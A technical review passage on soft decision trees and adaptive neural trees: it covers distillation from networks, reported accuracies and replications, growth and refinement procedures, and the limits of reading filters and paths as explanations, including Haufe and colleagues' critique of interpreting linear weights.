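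| Data set | Depth | Tree trained on labels | Distilled tree | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect4 | 8 | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported |
| Letter | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

The teacher for MNIST was a network with two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer, and the teacher for Letter was an ensemble of networks. On MNIST's 10,000 test images, distillation reduced the tree's errors from 555 to 324, which closed about half of the gap between the tree and the network, which made 79 errors. On Letter, distillation closed only about a sixth of the gap. The Connect4 figures are less impressive when compared with a trivial baseline. Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018), in *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, report that 65.83% of the positions are wins for the first player, so a model that always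 predicted a first-player win would be right about two thirds of the time.

Frosst and Hinton compared their soft tree on Connect4 with the hard oblique trees of *Efficient non-greedy optimization of decision trees* (2015), which had reached at most 76.50% at depth 8 and 77.45% at depth 20. The soft tree exceeded both figures even without a teacher.

Better training methods for hard trees have since removed much of this lead. *An Experimental Comparison of Old and New Decision Tree Algorithms* (Zharmagambetov, Hada and colleagues, 2019) tested tree alternating optimisation (TAO), which trains hard oblique trees without a teacher. TAO keeps the tree's shape fixed and improves its nodes in turn. At each node, it holds the subtrees below fixed, labels each training example that reaches the node with the branch that leads to the better prediction, and fits the node's weighted sum to those labels.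 The soft tree's gradient uses the same comparison between branches, through the difference between $C_R$ and $C_L$.

Over ten runs at depth 8, TAO averaged 94.74% on MNIST and 81.09% on Connect4. The distilled soft tree of 2017 clearly beats TAO on MNIST but not on Connect4. It is far behind on Letter, where TAO averaged 89.15% at depth 11 and even ordinary axis-aligned trees grown by CART, a standard algorithm from 1984, reached about 86%. Those trees were larger, with roughly 900 to 1,600 leaves compared with at most 512 in a tree of depth 9, and the training and test split may have differed. Still, a reader who wants an accurate tree for Letter would do better with CART than with the distilled soft tree.

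The soft tree's accuracy on MNIST comes more from its oblique splits than from its teacher. Liu and colleagues distilled a convolutional network with 99.25% accuracy into ordinary axis-aligned trees, and the tree of depth 8 reached 81.25%. Frosst and Hinton's soft tree of the same depth reached 94.45% without a teacher. The way a tree is trained can matter too. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) compared four classifiers on a bridge-maintenance task, and a soft tree with 64 leaves did significantly better than a hard oblique tree. The soft tree reached about 90%, compared with about 98% for a neural network and about 57% for an ordinary tree.

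Frosst and Hinton report accuracy but not fidelity, which is how often the tree gives the same output as its teacher. The reported accuracies limit the possible range of fidelity but do not determine it, so anyone who wanted to use the same tree as a surrogate would still have to measure its fidelity.

### Replications

Independent programmers have come close to the accuracy of the MNIST tree trained on labels. The PyTorch project *Soft Decision Tree* reached 94.15% at depth 5 and 94.38% at depth 7, compared with 94.45% for the original at depth 8. Both of the project's results are slightly optimistic because they are the best test accuracies from 40 passes through the training data. The small difference between them suggests that a depth-5 tree, which has 32 leaves, can achieve most of the accuracy. Another PyTorch version listed on Ecosyste.ms reached 92.95% after 40 passes with little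 tuning.

There is less evidence on the gain from distillation. In *distill nn tree*, a tree of depth 4 reached 80.88% accuracy when trained on the labels and 90.71% when trained on soft targets from a network with 99.29% accuracy. Frosst and Hinton also found a gain, but this one, at almost 10 percentage points, is about four times as large. Much of the difference may come from the low accuracy of the tree trained on labels. The other project's tree had only one more level and reached 94.15%, which suggests that poor training lowered the accuracy of the tree trained on labels at least as much as its small size did. The programmer did not search exhaustively for good settings and used batches of only four images, which give very noisy estimates of how evenly the lower nodes divide their inputs.

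Shamir's PyTorch implementation, released in December 2025, trains trees of depth 3 directly on labels, so it does not test distillation. Besides using the clinical data, Shamir generated artificial two-class problems with up to a million examples and 500 features, 30 of which affected the outcome. In most set-ups, the soft tree matched XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many trees, and did better than an ordinary tree, logistic regression and a random forest. Training typically took 30 to 60 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with a few seconds for the other methods.

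### The teacher's knowledge or smoother targets

Distillation adds what the network has learned about individual images to the targets. It also makes the targets less extreme, which may help training by itself. Uniform label smoothing does this without a teacher, for example by giving every image of a 3 a target of 0.91 for "3" and 0.01 for each of the other nine digits. Training a third tree on uniformly smoothed labels would separate the two effects, but neither Frosst and Hinton nor *distill nn tree* reports such a tree.

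The node gradient shows how the effects differ. Suppose a node leads to two leaves, one with 0.9 for "3" and 0.1 for "8", the other with the reverse. The difference $C_L - C_R$ determines how strongly an image influences the node's filter. With hard labels, a clear 3 and a 3 that resembles an 8 both have a strength of 2.20. If the teacher gives the clear 3 a probability of 0.99 and the ambiguous one 0.70, with the remainder on "8", the strengths become 2.15 and 0.88. The filter then depends mainly on the clear examples. Smoothing the label of every 3 to 0.95 gives both images a strength of 1.98, which reduces their influence equally.

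There is good evidence that soft targets carry knowledge when the student is itself a network. The small network that learned to recognise 3s without training on any is one example. Hinton and colleagues also trained a student only on images of 7s and 8s. It misclassified 47.3% of all test digits, but only 13.2% after they lowered its biases for 7 and 8. Uniform smoothing could not have produced this result, because it gives the eight missing digits identical targets, which cannot teach a student to tell them apart. Their large network had also trained on shifted copies of the digits, and the student benefited from this although its own training images were not shifted.

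A similar argument applies to the ordinary decision trees of Liu and colleagues, who trained each distilled tree to predict the network's raw scores, choosing splits that minimise the squared error. If the targets were labels coded as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the squared error around the mean would add up to $\sum_k p_k(1 - p_k)$, the Gini impurity. Uniform smoothing replaces the 1s and 0s with two other constants, which multiplies every squared error by the same factor, so the algorithm would choose the same splits and every leaf would predict the same class. Smoothing alone therefore cannot improve such a tree. Yet the distilled trees beat the trees grown with the Gini impurity at all five depths on both MNIST and Connect4, by between 0.8 and 4.8 percentage points. The improvement shrank to between 0.9 and 1.5 points when the trees could grow to any depth. It must come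 from the way the network's scores vary between images and between the wrong classes.

This argument does not carry over fully to soft trees, because uniform smoothing can change how gradient descent trains them. With hard labels, a leaf that receives only 3s keeps moving towards a probability of 1 for "3". If its probability for "8" falls to 0.0001, a stray 8 that reaches it has a loss of 9.2 and can disturb every filter on the path. With the smoothed labels of 0.91 and 0.01, the leaf settles at 0.91 and the stray 8 has a loss of about 4.6. The teacher's knowledge probably explains part of the gain on MNIST, since it helps both networks and ordinary trees, but the share that comes from easier training is unknown. That share may be large in the replication at depth 4, where the tree trained on labels did so badly.

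## Adaptive neural trees

Tanno and colleagues released the adaptive neural tree (ANT) in 2018 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2019. A soft decision tree applies every test to the original pixels, whereas an ANT transforms the data as it passes down the tree, so its tests apply to learned features. This makes the ANT more accurate but harder to interpret. The best single ANT made 64 errors on the MNIST test images, compared with 324 for Frosst and Hinton's distilled tree.

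### Routers, transformers and solvers

An adaptive neural tree is a binary tree with a router at each inner node, transformers on its edges and a solver at each leaf. A router gives the probability of taking the left branch. A transformer applies a nonlinear function to the data. For images, this is usually a convolutional layer followed by a step that sets negative values to zero. The layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image and produces one map of responses per kernel. A solver makes the prediction, using a linear model in the paper's experiments. The first transformer is on an edge above the root, so even the root's router works on features rather than the raw input.

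Suppose a photograph $\mathbf{x}$ enters a tree with two routers and three leaves. The transformer above the root computes $\mathbf{x}_0 = t_0(\mathbf{x})$, and the root's router gives a probability of $r_0(\mathbf{x}_0) = 0.98$ for going left. On the left edge, another transformer computes $\mathbf{x}_1 = t_1(\mathbf{x}_0)$. The second router gives $r_1(\mathbf{x}_1) = 0.03$ for left, and therefore 0.97 for right. A last transformer computes $\mathbf{x}_2 = t_2(\mathbf{x}_1)$, and the solver at the leaf gives "ship" a probability of 0.9. The path probability is

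$$r_0(\mathbf{x}_0)\,\big(1 - r_1(\mathbf{x}_1)\big) = 0.98 \times 0.97 \approx 0.95$$

so this leaf contributes 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, to the tree's probability for "ship". The full prediction is the same weighted average as in a soft decision tree, except that each leaf's distribution $Q^{\ell}$ now depends on the input:

$$\hat{y}_k(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{\ell} P^{\ell}(\mathbf{x})\, Q_k^{\ell}(\mathbf{x})$$

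Tanno and colleagues describe the model as a hierarchical mixture of experts in which each expert is a whole path from root to leaf. Two paths share all the transformers above the point where they split.

If every transformer is the identity function, which passes the data on unchanged, the ANT is a soft decision tree. If each router is also a single filter and each solver is a constant distribution, it is exactly Frosst and Hinton's tree. With linear solvers, it is Jordan and Jacobs's mixture of experts. An ANT that keeps its transformers but has no routers is an ordinary neural network with one path.

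An ANT's routers are much harder to read than a soft tree's filters. In MNIST-A, the most accurate of three configurations for MNIST, a router applies 40 kernels of 5 × 5 weights, averages each resulting map to one number and passes the 40 numbers through two further layers. Because it receives 40 maps from the transformer above it, its convolutional layer alone has 40 × 40 × 25 = 40,000 weights, compared with 784 in a filter on the raw image. These weights also apply to learned features rather than pixels, so nobody can display them as a picture of a digit. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes even soft oblique splits, which are simpler than an ANT's routers, as much less interpretable than ordinary splits. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) describes the choice of routing function as the core challenge in designing interpretable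 neural trees.

### Growing the tree

İrsoy and colleagues' soft trees grew by splitting one leaf at a time. An ANT can also grow by adding a layer. The program first sets aside 10% of the training data for validation and trains a root with one transformer and one solver. It then visits the leaves level by level and does the following at each one:

1. It freezes all existing parameters.
2. To test "split data", it adds a router and two new solvers at the leaf and trains only these.
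3. To test "deepen transform", it adds a transformer to the edge above the leaf, replaces the old solver with a new one and trains only these two modules.
4. It keeps the candidate with the lower validation loss, provided that this loss is lower than any before it. Otherwise it leaves the leaf as it was and doesn't return to it.

Growth ends when no leaves are left to try. Training uses the averaged loss from the previous section, with true labels as targets.

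Freezing the old parameters reduces the computation needed for each trial. Growing a tree for CIFAR-10 took between 0.7 and 1.3 hours on one graphics processor. Tanno and colleagues also gave routers and transformers similar numbers of parameters, so that neither had an advantage from size. However, the procedure is greedy. If a leaf would benefit from a transformer followed by a split, but from neither alone, both trials fail and the leaf stops growing.

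The result depends strongly on patience, the number of epochs (passes through the training data) a new module can go without improving on the validation data before its training stops. With a patience of 1, a CIFAR-10 tree stopped growing early and its validation accuracy levelled off at about 80%. With 15, new modules overfitted and accuracy was 87%. A patience of 5, which Tanno and colleagues used in all their main experiments, gave 91%. The shape of a finished tree therefore depends on the training settings as well as the data.

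Tanno and colleagues also trained adaptive neural trees on subsets of CIFAR-10 with between 50 and 45,000 images. Larger subsets generally produced trees with more parameters. The trees' accuracy advantage over a convolutional network of fixed size grew as the data became scarcer, reaching 13 percentage points.

A new split can also fail because of the way it starts. A programmer might replace a trained leaf with two copies of itself, so that the tree's predictions don't change at the moment of the split. Temel (2026), in *Four Ways to Grow a Classifier*, proves that such a split can never learn in a soft decision tree. Let $P$ be the probability of reaching the old leaf, $g$ the new node's probability of going right, and $Q_L$ and $Q_R$ the distributions of the two new leaves. Together they contribute

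$$o = P\,\big[\,g\,Q_R + (1 - g)\,Q_L\,\big], \qquad \frac{\partial o}{\partial g} = P\,(Q_R - Q_L)$$

to the prediction. The derivative is zero when the leaves are identical, so the new node receives no gradient. If $g$ also starts at 1/2, both leaves receive the same gradient and remain identical after every step.

Temel measured the loss of accuracy by deepening soft trees one level at a time, starting from a tree with two leaves. On seven data sets with between 4 and 11 classes, these trees were on average 40.2 percentage points less accurate than trees of the same depth trained from scratch. On 13 data sets with two classes, they were no less accurate on average, since two leaves are usually enough for two classes. Any small random difference between the new leaves solved the problem, and the size of the difference hardly mattered. An ANT avoids this problem if its two new solvers start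 with different weights.

Temel also grew soft trees one leaf at a time, starting each new pair of leaves from slightly different versions of the parent's distribution. On eight data sets with several classes, the accuracy of these trees came within 2.3 points of that of complete trees with 63 splits, with only 23% as many splits on average. This suggests that growing a tree can keep it much smaller with a modest loss of accuracy, but the result may not hold for large image collections, since the largest data set had 5,000 examples.

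### Joint refinement

After the tree stops growing, the program unfreezes all the parameters and trains them together, for 100 epochs on MNIST and 200 on CIFAR-10. The tree's shape stays fixed, but a router can now adapt to modules added after it was first trained. In every CIFAR-10 tree that Tanno and colleagues plotted, accuracy dropped at the start of this phase and then rose above its best value from the growth phase.

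Refinement often pushes the routers' probabilities towards 0 or 1. In one tree, the probability of reaching a particular leaf fell to 0.09% across the validation data, equivalent to four or five of the 5,000 images. Tanno and colleagues conclude that this branch could be removed with negligible effect on accuracy. The tree's error was also lower after refinement, which they take as a sign that joint training had corrected a poor split. The branch would still appear in a diagram of the tree, so a reader needs the path probabilities to see which branches are rarely used.

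### Accuracy in 2019 and since

Tanno and colleagues tested ANTs on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SARCOS, a data set for predicting the forces in a robot arm's seven joints from 21 measurements of its position and movement. They calculated predictions both from all paths and from a single path chosen greedily.

| Tree | Error, all paths | Error, one path | Parameters, all paths | Parameters, one path (average) |
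|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-A | 0.64% | 0.69% | 100,596 | 84,935 |
| MNIST-C | 1.62% | 1.68% | 39,670 | 7,956 |
| CIFAR10-A | 8.31% | 8.32% | 1.4 million | 1.0 million |
| SARCOS | 1.384 (mean squared error) | 1.542 | 103,823 | 61,640 |

On images, using only one path raised the error by at most 0.06 percentage points, because the routers give one branch a probability close to 1 for most inputs. On SARCOS it raised the error by 11%, so combining several leaves contributes more to the predictions there.

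The tree MNIST-C shows the benefit of dividing the data most clearly. Along one path, it uses about as many parameters as a linear classifier on the raw pixels, which has 7,840 parameters and an error of 7.91%. To check whether convolutions alone explained the difference in error, Tanno and colleagues widened the network along one of the tree's paths to the same number of parameters. This network had an error of 3.55%, about twice that of the tree.

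For CIFAR10-A, following one path reduces the number of parameters by more than a quarter, but the number of arithmetic operations falls by only about 4%, from 254 million to 243 million. This is probably because every path includes the layers near the root, which process the largest feature maps.

ANTs were competitive in 2019, but they did not have the lowest error on either image collection. MNIST-A did better than LeNet-5, a classic convolutional network with 431,000 parameters, which had an error of 0.82% in the same set-up. The best network in Tanno and colleagues' comparison reached 0.25%. On CIFAR-10, two networks with shortcut connections, ResNet-110 and DenseNet, had errors of 6.43% and 3.74%, although DenseNet needed 27.2 million parameters. The ANT had the lowest error of all the models compared only on SARCOS. When it used a single path, its error there was 1.542, higher than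 the 1.444 of gradient-boosted trees, a large ensemble of ordinary trees. By 2021, another neural tree had reduced the error on CIFAR-10 to 5.67%.

### Learned features or the tree

An ANT predicts using both learned features and a hierarchy of branches. To separate their contributions, Tanno and colleagues grew trees with one of the two growth options switched off, which produces either an ordinary network or a soft decision tree. The table gives errors for predictions that use all paths through the tree.

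| Configuration | Full ANT | Without routers | Without transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-A | 8.31% | 9.29% | 39.29% |
| CIFAR10-B | 9.15% | 11.08% | 43.09% |
| CIFAR10-C | 9.31% | 11.61% | 48.59% |
| MNIST-A | 0.64% | 0.74% | 3.18% |
| MNIST-C | 1.62% | 3.71% | 5.70% |
| SARCOS (mean squared error) | 1.38 | 2.51 | 2.12 |

The full model did best every time, and Tanno and colleagues conclude that combining branches and transformers is justified. How much each part contributes matters more to anyone who wants to use the tree as an explanation. On CIFAR10-A, removing the branches lowers accuracy by about 1 percentage point, while removing the transformers lowers it by 31, so most of the accuracy comes from learned features. A diagram of the tree shows where the branches divide and which classes go down each of them, but it shows the transformers only as dots on the edges, with no indication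 of what they compute.

The routers in the trees without transformers still had convolutional layers, so they could learn features for choosing a branch. They could not pass those features on, so each solver had to classify the original pixels. The solver in CIFAR10-A also averages each map to one number, which would reduce a photograph to its average red, green and blue. This averaging cannot be the main reason for the high error, because CIFAR10-B's solver doesn't use it and that model did even worse without transformers.

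On MNIST-A, the tree without transformers had an error of 3.18%, about the same as the 3.24% of Frosst and Hinton's distilled tree. Handwritten digits are simple enough for a soft tree to classify fairly well from raw pixels, but photographs are not. SARCOS was an exception to the general pattern because removing the routers did more harm than removing the transformers. Its inputs are 21 physical measurements that are already informative, so learning features from them is less necessary.

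Li, Song and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Neural Trees*, find that models combining trees and networks often trade accuracy against interpretability. A common solution is to give the tree learned representations instead of raw inputs. Two of the six ANTs for images, MNIST-A and CIFAR10-C, use this approach fully. All their transformers come before the first split, so each model is a convolutional network with a soft tree on top of its features.

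### Evidence that the routing is meaningful

Tanno and colleagues found that branches often specialise in certain classes, although the training objective does not require it. In one tree for CIFAR-10, one router separates man-made objects from natural ones, and another separates road vehicles from other vehicles. Their diagram of this hierarchy shows the tree before refinement, when joint training emptied one of its branches.

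They also warn against reading too much into such groups. A hierarchy that makes sense to people is not necessarily the best one for the task, and some data sets may have no underlying hierarchy. They give the example of MNIST, since digits have no obvious family tree. In their view, the important result is that the model learns when to share features between classes and when to separate them. Whether a hierarchy of classes explains an individual prediction is a further question. Tanno (2019), in *How to Combine Neural Networks and Decision Trees*, a talk in London, listed evaluating interpretability as one of the remaining challenges.

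To test whether it matters which leaf makes the prediction, Tanno and colleagues also took each test image's prediction from the leaf it was least likely to reach. The error rose from 0.69% to 86.18% for MNIST-A and from 8.32% to 74.28% for CIFAR10-A. Guessing at random among ten classes gives an error of 90%. MNIST-C's error reached 98.84%, which is worse than guessing and would be expected if its leaves predict only the classes that usually reach them.

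The leaves are therefore not interchangeable. But a tree that divided the digits into arbitrary groups, such as 0, 4 and 7 on one side and the rest on the other, would probably give a similar result, because each leaf could still classify only the digits in its own group. The experiment is good evidence that the routing matters to the prediction, but it doesn't show that the routers divide images by criteria a person would recognise.

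### Starting from a trained network

Tanno and colleagues initialised the transformers and routers of the tree CIFAR10-A* from a trained convolutional network. (Their discussion calls it "ANT-MNIST-A*", but their results list it under CIFAR-10.) Its error was 6.72%, close to ResNet-110's 6.43%. They see its large improvement over CIFAR10-A, which came from a better starting point, as a sign that their training method could be improved.

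This variant inherits the earlier network's weights, but that does not make it an explanation of the network. It was trained only on the true labels, and nothing kept the weights near their starting values. The network had a single path, so the tree's branching cannot describe any branching in the network. Tanno and colleagues wanted a more accurate classifier, so they had no reason to measure how often the two models agree, and they did not.

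Programmers also transfer knowledge in the opposite direction, from a tree to a network. According to Li and colleagues, this began with entropy nets around 1990, which turned each test of a tree into one unit and each path into another. *TreePIN²* (2026) does something similar with modern training methods. It replaces each test on a feature with a pair of sigmoids, one per branch, and joins the tests along a path with

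$$h' = \max(0,\; h + q - 1)$$

where $h$ is the activity of the path so far and $q$ is the response to the next test. If both are 1 the result is 1, and if either is 0 the result is 0, so the unit works as a logical "and". For values in between it is stricter than a soft tree's product. Eight responses of 0.9 give 0.2, whereas their product is 0.43.

Every unit in such a network starts with a known meaning. *TreePIN²* then optimises the whole network together, which can change what the units compute, just as training can move CIFAR10-A* away from the network it started from. *Symbolic Branch Networks* (2025) describes a more cautious method that converts an ensemble of trees into a network whose hidden units correspond to branches. In a fully symbolic version, training adjusts only a few scaling and normalisation values and leaves the connections between units unchanged, so the units keep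 their meaning.

### Later neural trees

In *Self-born Wiring for Neural Trees*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021) criticised the way ANTs grow as greedy and prone to poor local solutions. Their method, SeBoW, starts with too many modules and removes most of them. It takes the layout of an existing network, such as the image classifier VGG-13, and divides the kernels of its later sections into groups. For CIFAR-10, this gives 1, 2, 4 and 8 groups in four successive sections. A "sender" after each group calculates probabilities for the groups in the next section, and a "receiver" before each group chooses a single parent, which produces a tree. SeBoW trains all these parts together, discards groups that receive less than half of an equal share of the probability, and retrains the remaining tree from scratch.

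Chen and colleagues call VGG-13 the "mother" network, but it only provides the layout, and the finished tree doesn't imitate its outputs.

On CIFAR-10, the largest SeBoW tree reached 94.33% accuracy with 5.8 million parameters, compared with 91.69% for CIFAR10-A with 1.4 million. The smallest SeBoW tree still reached 93.45% with only 1.0 million. Only part of this improvement comes from a better tree. When Chen and colleagues removed the receivers from the smallest version, the search always ended in a chain with no branches, which reached 92.55%. The chain was already more accurate than the ANT, perhaps partly because its modules include batch normalisation, a standard aid to training that the ANT's modules lack. Branching added 0.9 points, close to the 1 point that routers add in CIFAR10-A.

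The smallest SeBoW tree has one group in each of its first three sections and three in the last, so its only branching is a three-way split at the end. On CIFAR-100, the search for the largest version produced a chain of four groups with no branches. This chain reached 74.59% accuracy, better than both VGG-13 and ResNet-18, but it is an ordinary network and has no tree path for a reader to follow.

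Other successors keep the ANT's components but use them for different tasks. *Tree Variational Autoencoders* (Manduchi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2023) introduced TreeVAE, which groups unlabelled data by learning to compress and reconstruct it. It has routers and transformations, but each leaf has a decoder instead of a solver. It also grows much like an ANT. The program selects the leaf that receives the most examples, attaches two children, trains only the new part and finally refines the whole tree. During refinement it deliberately deletes branches that receive almost no examples, whereas in the ANT this pruning happened by chance. *TreeDiffusion* (2024) combines the same kind of tree with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. *From GNNs to Trees* (2025) uses a tree with learned routers for networks that process graphs, and follows the most probable path through the tree.

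Three of these methods produced different hierarchies for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The ANT separates man-made objects from natural ones. TreeVAE separates vehicles from animals, with planes and ships close together. It was trained without labels, but Manduchi and colleagues trained this version to treat altered copies of an image alike, which builds in some knowledge of what should not matter. The largest SeBoW tree first separates cars and trucks from everything else, which leaves planes and ships with the animals. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because planes resemble birds in shape, but they don't test this, and they repeat the warning that human intuition about classes need not match the best architecture. Because accurate trees can group planes with either cars or frogs, neither grouping can be read simply as a fact about the photographs.

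## What a path through the tree tells a reader

Frosst and Hinton built their tree so that a reader could explain any classification by examining the filters between the root and the chosen leaf. Their argument has three premises:

1. The prediction depends only on the path.
2. The path is short.
3. A reader can understand each decision on the path.

### What the path leaves out

If the tree uses the greedy walk, the prediction depends only on the nodes along the path. If it chooses the most probable leaf or averages the leaves, the prediction also depends on nodes off the path. In the 2026 doctoral thesis *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Sascha Marton names two drawbacks of soft trees. A reader has to consider several paths at once, and cannot interpret a leaf's output on its own because the tree weights it by the path probability. Both drawbacks apply to the averaged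 predictions of the soft trees in the thesis, but the greedy walk avoids them.

Even under the greedy walk, the path explains why an input reached a particular leaf, but not fully why it received its class. A tree with 256 leaves for ten digits has about 26 leaves per digit on average, so the path to one leaf describes only one of many ways to be classified as a 3. Some decisions on the path may make no difference to the class. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2020) describes a tree for cart pole, a task in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Two of the tree's tests led to the same action whatever their result.

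A reader can check whether a single decision on the path determined the class by reversing it and following the greedy walk from there. If the class stays the same, that decision alone did not determine it. In a tree eight levels deep, reversing the root decision means evaluating up to seven more filters, reversing the next one up to six, and so on. Checking every decision takes up to 28 filters beyond the eight on the original path.

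The list of left and right turns also doesn't show how close each decision was. A node that gave the chosen branch a probability of 0.51 looks the same on the list as one that gave it 0.99, so a useful explanation has to include the branch probabilities.

### How much there is to read

A path through Frosst and Hinton's MNIST tree uses eight of the tree's 255 filters. Each filter has 784 weights, so the path has 6,272 weights, plus eight biases and the ten probabilities at the leaf. Because each decision has 784 terms, the number of decisions is a poor measure of the reader's work, even though eight is few compared with the computation in a network. A path through an ordinary tree of the same depth would have eight features and eight thresholds.

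A path is easier to read when the inputs are images, because a reader can look at a filter as a picture and take in its 784 weights at a glance. Frosst and Hinton say they concentrated on spatial data for the sake of visualisation. Their Letter data set has only 16 attributes, so a path of nine filters has 144 weights, but these don't form a picture and a reader has to go through them as numbers.

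Authors also print smaller trees than the ones they evaluate. Frosst and Hinton show an MNIST tree of depth 4, with 15 filters, but their best accuracy comes from a tree of depth 8. Marton reduced the size of a soft tree from 7 to 4 to draw it.

Marton's drawing belongs to a comparison of soft and hard trees for cart pole. The program sees only four measurements, so the weighted sums are about as short as they can be. At the root of the hard tree, the test is whether the pole's velocity is at most −0.800. At the root of the soft tree, the probability of taking one of the branches is

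$$\sigma(-1.14\,s_0 - 0.30\,s_1 + 0.94\,s_2 + 0.11\,s_3 + 0.99)$$

where $s_0$ is the cart's position, $s_1$ its velocity, $s_2$ the pole's angle and $s_3$ the pole's velocity. Marton judges the hard test to be much easier to interpret, and it is hard to disagree. The difference between the complete trees is less clear. The hard tree in the comparison has 59 nodes, which means 29 tests, while a soft tree of depth 4 has 15 tests with five numbers each. The thesis also proposes the method that trained the hard tree, and the comparison is Marton's own judgement without any participants.

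To judge how much a measurement matters, a reader needs to know its range as well as its weight. At the soft root, position and angle have weights of similar size. In the usual version of the task, a run ends when the cart is 2.4 units from the centre or the pole leans by about 0.21 radians. If the weights apply to these units, the position can change the score by up to 2.7 in either direction and the angle by only 0.2.

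### Reading a filter

Frosst and Hinton give two examples to support their claim that readers can understand the tree's decisions. In the MNIST tree of depth 4, the only likely classes below the rightmost inner node are 3 and 8. They say the node's filter responds to ink in two areas, where extra strokes would join the ends of a 3 to make an 8. They conclude from the filter at the root of the Connect4 tree that there are two types of game, one in which the players have placed pieces at the edges of the board and one in which they have placed them in the centre. They say these types develop so differently that separating them at the root was useful.

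Both readings are plausible, but they are the authors' own interpretations of pictures, and the paper reports no test of either. Several tests would be possible for the 3 and the 8. The node's score is a sum over pixels, so the difference between the average score of an 8 and that of a 3 is also a sum over pixels:

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot (\boldsymbol{\mu}_8 - \boldsymbol{\mu}_3) = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{two areas}} w_j\,(\mu_{8,j} - \mu_{3,j}) \;+\; \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{the rest}} w_j\,(\mu_{8,j} - \mu_{3,j})$$

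Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}_8$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_3$ are the average images of the two digits at that node. If the reading is right, the two areas should account for most of the difference. A stricter test would set all the other weights to zero, adjust the bias and count how many 3s and 8s still take the same branch. Researchers could also give people the description in words and ask them to predict the branch for new images.

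The Connect4 reading needs more evidence because it includes a claim about the game. Counting the pieces at the edges and in the centre would show whether these counts predict the root's branch, but somebody would have to study the games to find out whether the two types develop differently. The split may also result from the penalty that encourages nodes to use both branches equally. This penalty is strongest at the root, so training favours a root filter that divides the positions evenly, even if a less even division would separate the outcomes better. The distilled tree is also wrong about nearly one position in five, so its splits are weak evidence about the game.

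A node's decision about a single image is also hard to explain, because pixel $j$ contributes $w_j x_j$ to the node's score, and the value of $x_j$ depends on how the programmer coded the pixels. Suppose a pixel has a weight of 2 and a brightness of 0.9, and its average brightness is 0.8. If black counts as zero, the pixel contributes 1.8. Many programmers first subtract the average from every image, as Tanno and colleagues did for MNIST, and the pixel then contributes only 0.2. With the bias adjusted to match, both versions of the node make identical decisions. The pixel's importance to the decision therefore depends on whether the reader compares the image with a black one or an average one.

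Frosst and Hinton argue that their tree avoids the problems of two existing methods for explaining networks. One method uses gradient descent to find an input that strongly activates a hidden unit, but many other inputs have the same effect. A picture of a node's filter has a similar limitation. If pixel values can be negative, the input of a given length with the highest weighted sum is proportional to the filter, so this method would find the same picture for the node. Many images that look nothing like the picture receive the same score. The filter still has an advantage over the picture of a hidden unit, because a reader can use it to calculate the node's score directly for any input.

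The other method, LIME, fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. It needs a new model for every region of inputs, whereas a soft tree uses the same filters everywhere. This is also an advantage of the soft tree, although its filters describe the tree and not the network that trained it.

### Weights that cancel noise

A more general objection to reading filters comes from brain research, where scientists train linear classifiers on recordings and look at the weights to see which parts of the brain are involved. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a measurement can have a large weight even if it contains no information about the class.

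In their simplest example, one channel records a signal $s$ together with a disturbance $d$, such as the heartbeat, and a second channel records only the disturbance:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The best filter is $(1, -1)$, because $x_1 - x_2 = s$. Only the first channel contains the signal, and the second is useful only because subtracting it removes the disturbance from the first. Because both weights are the same size, a reader might wrongly conclude that the signal is present in both channels.

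The same could happen with the 3 and the 8. Suppose people write with pens of different thickness, and a thick pen spreads some ink into the gaps of a 3. The brightness of the gaps then depends on both the pen and whether the loops are closed. The brightness of the curve on the right, which both digits share, depends mostly on the pen. A good filter would subtract some of the brightness on the right from the brightness in the gaps. Its picture would show strong negative weights on the right, and a reader might wrongly conclude that an 8 has less ink there than a 3.

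A channel that carries no information about the class can even receive the larger weight. In a second example, Haufe and colleagues gave two classes different averages in $x_1$ and the same average in $x_2$, with noise that was negatively correlated between the channels. The correlation with the class was 0.83 for $x_1$ and 0.04 for $x_2$ when each was used alone. The best linear classifier reached a correlation of 0.92 with the weights $(1, 2)$, which gave the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one.

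They also ran a simulation with 64 channels in an 8 × 8 grid, like a very small image. The signal was in the two corners on the left, and a much stronger disturbance was in the two corners at the top. They trained logistic regression, which is the same as a soft tree with one inner node, on 100 artificial data sets of 1,000 samples each. All versions of the filter had large weights in the top right corner, where there was no signal. The correlation between the filter and the true location of the signal was 0.44 without regularisation, 0.65 with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, and 0.76 with one that keeps all weights small. A filter with fewer weights is easier to read, but in this simulation it could still have large weights where there was no signal.

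Haufe and colleagues propose a correction for linear models. For a single score $\hat{s} = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}$, they replace the filter with a pattern

$$\mathbf{a} \propto \Sigma_x \mathbf{w} = \mathrm{Cov}[\mathbf{x}, \hat{s}]$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the data. The pattern shows how strongly each channel varies together with the score. In the first example, if signal and disturbance are uncorrelated, $x_1$ has a covariance with the score equal to the variance of $s$, and $x_2$ has a covariance of zero. The pattern is therefore $(1, 0)$, which correctly locates the signal. In the simulation, the patterns had correlations of between 0.96 and 0.99 with the true location, and they varied much less than the filters from one data set to the next.

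One can do the same calculation at each node of a soft tree, weighting each training image by its probability of reaching that node. The reader would then have two pictures per node, the filter and the pattern. If the filter's score still contains noise, the pattern will too.

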